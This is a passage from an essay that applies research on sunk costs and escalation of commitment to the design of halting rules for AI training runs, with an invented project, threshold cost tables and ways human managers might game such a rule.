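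Later researchers have had trouble repeating this result. Michał Białek and two colleagues gave the same task to 365 Polish speakers and reported in Economics and Business Review (2021) that it made no difference who had made the first choice. People gave more to the programme that was doing well. The replication did not ask participants to briefly justify their first choice, as Staw's students had done, and writing that justification may have strengthened the students' attachment to it. Singer and Singer (1986) had also found no escalation under Staw's key condition. FORRT's replication catalogue page, *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, lists a mixed result from 2022, and *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) found partial support.

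*Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues, 2012) reviewed more than 160 studies and found strong evidence that people who have already spent more money or time on a project escalate their commitment to it more. A review of that size carries more weight than any one replication, but if journals were less willing to print studies that found no effect, the review will have overstated the effect.

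### The pull of being almost finished

Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, asked students to imagine running an aircraft company that had put $10 million into a plane that radar could not detect. With the project 90% complete, a rival began selling a plane that also evaded radar and was faster and cheaper to run. Of 48 students, 41 would spend the last 10% of the money. In a different group, only 10 of 60 would spend the company's last $1 million on starting such a plane against the same rival.

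In a follow-up, the students with money already invested also thought the plane more likely to succeed financially, putting its chances at 41% on average, compared with 34% for those starting fresh. A board that has already paid for most of a training run may likewise put too much trust in the safety team's forecast.

Arkes and Blumer blamed the money already spent. But the plane in the first version was also nearly finished, so their experiment could not separate the two causes. Conlon and Garland (1993), in *The Role of Project Completion Information in Resource Allocation Decisions*, varied them independently. In their second experiment, 226 business students read that a company had spent either $1 million or $9 million on a project that was either 10% or 90% complete, and that a competitor had a better product. The students then gave the percentage likelihood that they would approve another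 $1 million:

| Already spent | Project 10% complete | Project 90% complete |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 40 | 59 |
| $9 million | 39 | 58 |

The amount already spent made almost no difference, but being close to completion added about 19 points. A larger experiment with 582 students found a similar effect for the next $1 million, with averages of 60 at 10% complete and 72 at 90%. The effect was the same whether the competitor's product was better or worse. In the second experiment, it also didn't matter whether students had made the original investment themselves, though Conlon and Garland doubted that a short written scenario could make anyone feel very responsible.

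They suggest that finishing the project replaces making money as the goal. Mark Keil and two colleagues reported a similar completion effect in software projects in 1995. Some people have claimed that software projects are especially prone to this overcommitment, but *A Meta-Analysis Comparing the Sunk Cost Effect for IT and Non-IT Projects* noted that nobody had yet compared the size of the sunk cost effect in IT and non-IT projects.

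This is a problem for anyone who wants to use percentage complete as evidence. A board uses the percentage to judge whether a safeguard will be ready, but a high figure may itself make the board want to continue. High figures are also often the least reliable, because of the 90% syndrome. In an AI project, the training run may be nearly finished too, which could make the board even more inclined to continue.

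Showing the board how much work remains would probably help. In the invented project, "65 points to go, or 11 months at the present pace" is less encouraging than a percentage that rises every month. Nobody seems to have tested this on a safety board.

### When finishing is the rational choice

People also finish projects they should not have started for reasons other than bias. Suppose a training run costs $1 billion, the model would be worth $1.5 billion, and an unfinished safeguard adds $600 million of expected harm.

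Value before starting = 1.5 − 1.0 − 0.6 = −$0.1 billion

Value with 90% of the money spent = 1.5 − 0.1 − 0.6 = +$0.8 billion

A developer that ignored its past spending, as economists recommend, would refuse to start this run but would finish it once 90% of it was paid for, even though the expected harm is the same in both cases. If the developer expects other people to bear most of that harm, it will be even more inclined to finish.

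Arkes and Blumer quote a nuclear industry executive who planned to take advantage of people's reluctance to abandon a project they have already spent money on. He wanted to get plants under construction before opponents could challenge the licences, because by then "no one in their right mind will stop us". A halting rule therefore works best if it applies before the expensive stage begins. A rule that applies later should pause the run rather than cancel it, so that the money already spent isn't wasted.

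### People admire those who persist

Colleagues may also reward an executive for carrying on. In experiments reported in a Harvard dissertation, Umphres (2020) found that 2,754 American adults rated decision-makers as more competent, warm and confident if they stuck with something they had already invested in. The pattern reversed when there was no earlier investment. Dorison, Umphres and Lerner (2021), in *Staying the Course*, ran three more experiments with 3,888 people and concluded that those who persist in this way are more trusted and more trustworthy.

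Observers therefore have some reason to admire persistence. But an executive who halts a project because of a forecast may look weak to colleagues, even if the forecast was right. A rule that halts the project automatically could spare the executive some of this criticism, because the executive would not have made a personal decision to halt.

### What reduces escalation

*Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain* (Boulding, Morgan and Staelin, 1997) tested five remedies on senior executives who had to decide whether to withdraw a failing new product. Bringing in a new person to make that decision worked best, slightly better than committing the executives at launch to a stopping rule set by the researchers. Giving executives better information didn't help much, and neither did letting them write their own stopping rule. None of the remedies completely removed the bias toward keeping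 the product.

Under most AI safety policies, the developer writes its own rule and then applies it, which resembles one of the remedies that failed. These results suggest that somebody other than the project's managers should set the threshold and somebody new should apply it.

Liang (2021), in *The goal is attainable*, found a situation in which even those two remedies may not help. He gave MBA students the case of a company whose new valve had won 23.75% of its market after two years. Some of them had read that its share must be at least 25%. The figures below are the percentages who chose to continue:

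| | With the 25% rule | Without a rule |
|---|---|---|
| Students who had launched the product | 76.7 | 66.7 |
| New decision-makers | 68.8 | 35.5 |

The rule made new decision-makers almost twice as likely to continue. In a second study, some students read that the company should terminate the product if its share fell below 10%, and then that the share was 9.5%. Of these students, 60% continued anyway, compared with 43% of those who weren't given the rule, though the difference could be due to chance.

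Liang's explanation is that the threshold becomes a new, easier goal, and people try harder when they have almost reached a goal. A simpler explanation may be that students took the threshold as a sign of what the company considered acceptable, so 23.75% looked like a small miss. Either way, a rule that leaves the decision open can do harm when a project narrowly fails it. A developer with a threshold of 0.80 shouldn't hold a vote on whether a result of 0.78 is close enough.

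Holding people accountable for how they reached a decision has less support as a remedy. FORRT's *Deescalation strategies* reports that a 2021 replication could not reproduce the original benefit. OpenAI's practice of counting safety cases in leaders' performance reviews may be useful for other reasons, but it does not replace a rule that stops the run.

### Do the experiments apply to companies?

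The stakes in most of these experiments were imaginary. In *Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect* (Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell, 2020), people worked to earn a lottery ticket and could then swap it for one that was better in every way, but 23% kept the worse ticket. The effect is real, but that share is far smaller than the 85% who would have finished the outdated plane. Arkes and Blumer also ran a small test with real theatre customers, in which those who had paid full price for a season ticket used more of their tickets than those with a discount, but only during the first half of the season.

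Meyer (2012) points out in *Early termination of failing projects* that much of the research describes a simple project at a single moment. A real board sees a project many times, knows the people involved and may own shares in the company. However, Liang reports that Sleesman and colleagues found no difference between students and working professionals. In *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions*, Dunegan, Barton and Duchon ran their test in a working organisation and found conditional support for separating the first decision from later ones.

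Companies may rarely use stopping rules. Liang cites a 2014 study of product development in which no team reported using one to limit escalation.

Subjects in this research usually faced a failing project, whereas a developer that is behind on safety may have a model that is doing very well. In Conlon and Garland's first experiment, students put the likelihood of further funding at 77% when their product was better than the competitor's and 54% when it was worse. A safety rule will often have to stop the kind of project that people most want to continue. The experiments are therefore a fair guide to writing such a rule, but a developer can't use them to predict how often it will hold.

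### A rule for the invented project

At month 6 the invented project has passed outside tests on 35 of the 50 points it had planned. Its forecast finish is month 17.1, and the chance that its safety work finishes before the dangerous capability arrives is about 0.20. Its board could have adopted this rule before training began:

| Part of the rule | Wording |
|---|---|
| Measure | Each month, the tester counts the points that have passed an outside test and forecasts the finish from the pace so far. The tester then estimates the chance that the safety work finishes before the dangerous capability arrives. |
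| Who verifies it | An outside tester, hired by the board's safety committee for a fixed two-year term. Staff may submit evidence but may not change a figure. |
| Threshold | If tested points are below 80% of the original plan, the committee reviews the project within 14 days. If the chance is below 0.80, the project pauses. |
| Response | The developer pauses every training run on a list agreed in advance. Safety work continues. |
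| Default | Three working days after a count is due, the computers stop accepting the listed runs unless the tester has confirmed a chance of at least 0.80. |
| Restart test | Weight security and monitoring have passed outside tests on the system that will run the training, and the chance has been at least 0.80 for two months in a row. |
| Exceptions | Only the safety committee may grant one, by a recorded vote that excludes anyone responsible for the run. It lasts 30 days. The chair publishes the figures, the reason and any dissent before training resumes. |
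| Changes to the rule | A stricter rule applies at once. A weaker one applies 90 days after publication. |

The project fails both thresholds at month 6. Because none of its weight security has passed a test, the right response is to pause training as well as hold back the release.

The default matters most when people disagree. With this default, the run stops if the tester is late, the committee is split or nobody wants to be blamed. A developer could probably build it into a stop control like OpenAI's Control Room. The psychological drawback is that asking for an exception becomes the active choice, and Białek and colleagues list the urge to do something after bad news among the causes of escalation. That is a reason to make exceptions public and short.

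Training until month 12 and pausing then would be risky, though training managers might reasonably argue for it because the capability is still eight months away. The capability could arrive early, and by month 12 the run would be closer to completion, when people find it hardest to stop.

For a 0.80 chance, the developer would have to pause long enough to delay the capability's expected arrival by about six months, from month 14 to month 20, unless the safety team sped up.

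The original plan, with its 71% chance of finishing the safety work first, would also have failed this rule. To pass at the start, the developer would have needed to schedule that work to finish by about month 11 instead of month 12. Changing a plan at that point costs little because nobody has paid for the run yet.

### Where to set the threshold

A strict threshold halts some projects whose safeguards would have been ready in time, and a loose one lets through some whose safeguards will be late. Suppose a tester reviews 100 projects and estimates each one's chance of finishing its safety work in time, with 20 projects at each of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. Suppose also that these estimates are accurate, so 2 of the 20 projects given a 10% chance would be ready in time.

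A needless halt costs $100 million in this example. The last three columns show the total cost of needless and missed halts, with each column assuming a different cost for a missed halt.

| Pause if the chance is below | Needless halts | Missed halts | Missed halt costs $100 million | Missed halt costs $500 million | Missed halt costs $2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never pause | 0 | 50 | $5.0bn | $25.0bn | $100.0bn |
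| 0.2 | 2 | 32 | $3.4bn | $16.2bn | $64.2bn |
| 0.4 | 8 | 18 | $2.6bn | $9.8bn | $36.8bn |
| 0.6 | 18 | 8 | $2.6bn | $5.8bn | $17.8bn |
| 0.8 | 32 | 2 | $3.4bn | $4.2bn | $7.2bn |
| Always pause | 50 | 0 | $5.0bn | $5.0bn | $5.0bn |

If the two mistakes are equally bad, a threshold of 0.4 or 0.6 is best. If a missed halt is five times as bad, 0.8 is best, which is why the rule above uses it. If it is twenty times as bad, none of these projects should continue, because even a 0.9 chance is too low. The developer would then need stronger evidence of safety.

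The sums are invented, and a large developer's would probably be bigger, but the choice depends only on their ratio. For severe harms, that ratio is very uncertain. A board should still write down the ratio it uses, because otherwise it can change its estimate of the harm when a pause becomes expensive.

A threshold of 0.8 halts 80 of the 100 projects, and 32 of those halts turn out to be needless. After two or three halts that seem to have protected nobody, managers will want to ignore the next one, even though the rule has the lowest total cost at the middle ratio. The board should tell everyone at the start that about two in five halts will look like mistakes afterwards.

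### Trying to get round the rule

The easiest way to cheat is to inflate the estimates slightly. Suppose every project in the example reports a chance one step too high, so that 0.1 becomes 0.3 and 0.7 becomes 0.9. A threshold of 0.8 then has the same effect as a threshold of 0.6 with honest estimates. Missed halts, at $500 million each, rise from 2 to 8, and the total cost rises from $4.2 billion to $5.8 billion. Inflating the estimate would achieve nothing in the invented project, because even the team's optimistic count gives a chance of only 0.66, which is below 0.8. A strict threshold leaves the team less to gain from arguing about the 13 untested points.

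A team could also repeat a test until the safeguard passes. If a faulty safeguard has a 20% chance of passing by luck on each attempt, it has a 49% chance of passing at least once in three attempts. The tester should therefore report every attempt and allow another only after the engineers have changed something.

The capability forecast is the weakest part of the rule. Moving the expected date from month 14 to month 21 would raise the chance from 0.20 to about 0.86 without improving any safeguard. The rule therefore assigns this forecast to the tester, but a tester can also be wrong. Claiming that the date is very uncertain wouldn't help the developer. As long as the safety work is expected to finish after the capability arrives, more uncertainty can bring the chance closer to 0.5 under the bell-curve formula but never above it.

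Managers may try to move the baseline by issuing a new plan with later dates. That wouldn't help them under this rule, because the review threshold uses the original plan and the forecast uses only the remaining work and the pace so far.

Removing work is harder to guard against. If the managers dropped the 10 unfinished points of alignment testing, the forecast finish would move earlier, to month 15.4, and the chance would rise to 0.35. Anyone should be able to add work to the plan, but removing it should require the tester's agreement.

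Pressure from rivals tests a halting rule more seriously, because it can be a good reason to change the decision. A needless halt costs more when a competitor is close behind. If a needless halt cost $500 million, as much as a missed halt, instead of $100 million, the right threshold for continuing would fall to 0.5. The invented project would still have to pause based on its tested figure but could continue based on the team's figure. Continuing at a chance of about 0.20 would be right only if a needless halt cost roughly $2 billion, twenty times the original estimate.

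The board could allow for this by setting a second, lower threshold in advance and specifying what evidence about rivals would trigger it. The tester would then check that evidence. Without such a clause, executives who feared a competitor would ask for an exception, and the committee would have to judge under pressure whether their fears were justified. Certification under Nunn-McCurdy has the same weakness.

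A board can repeal its own rule however it is worded, as Anthropic did with its general promise to pause. The 90-day notice at least prevents the board from doing so during a crisis, and gives employees, investors and officials time to object. To make the rule firmer, the developer would have to put it in a contract or licence that somebody else can enforce.
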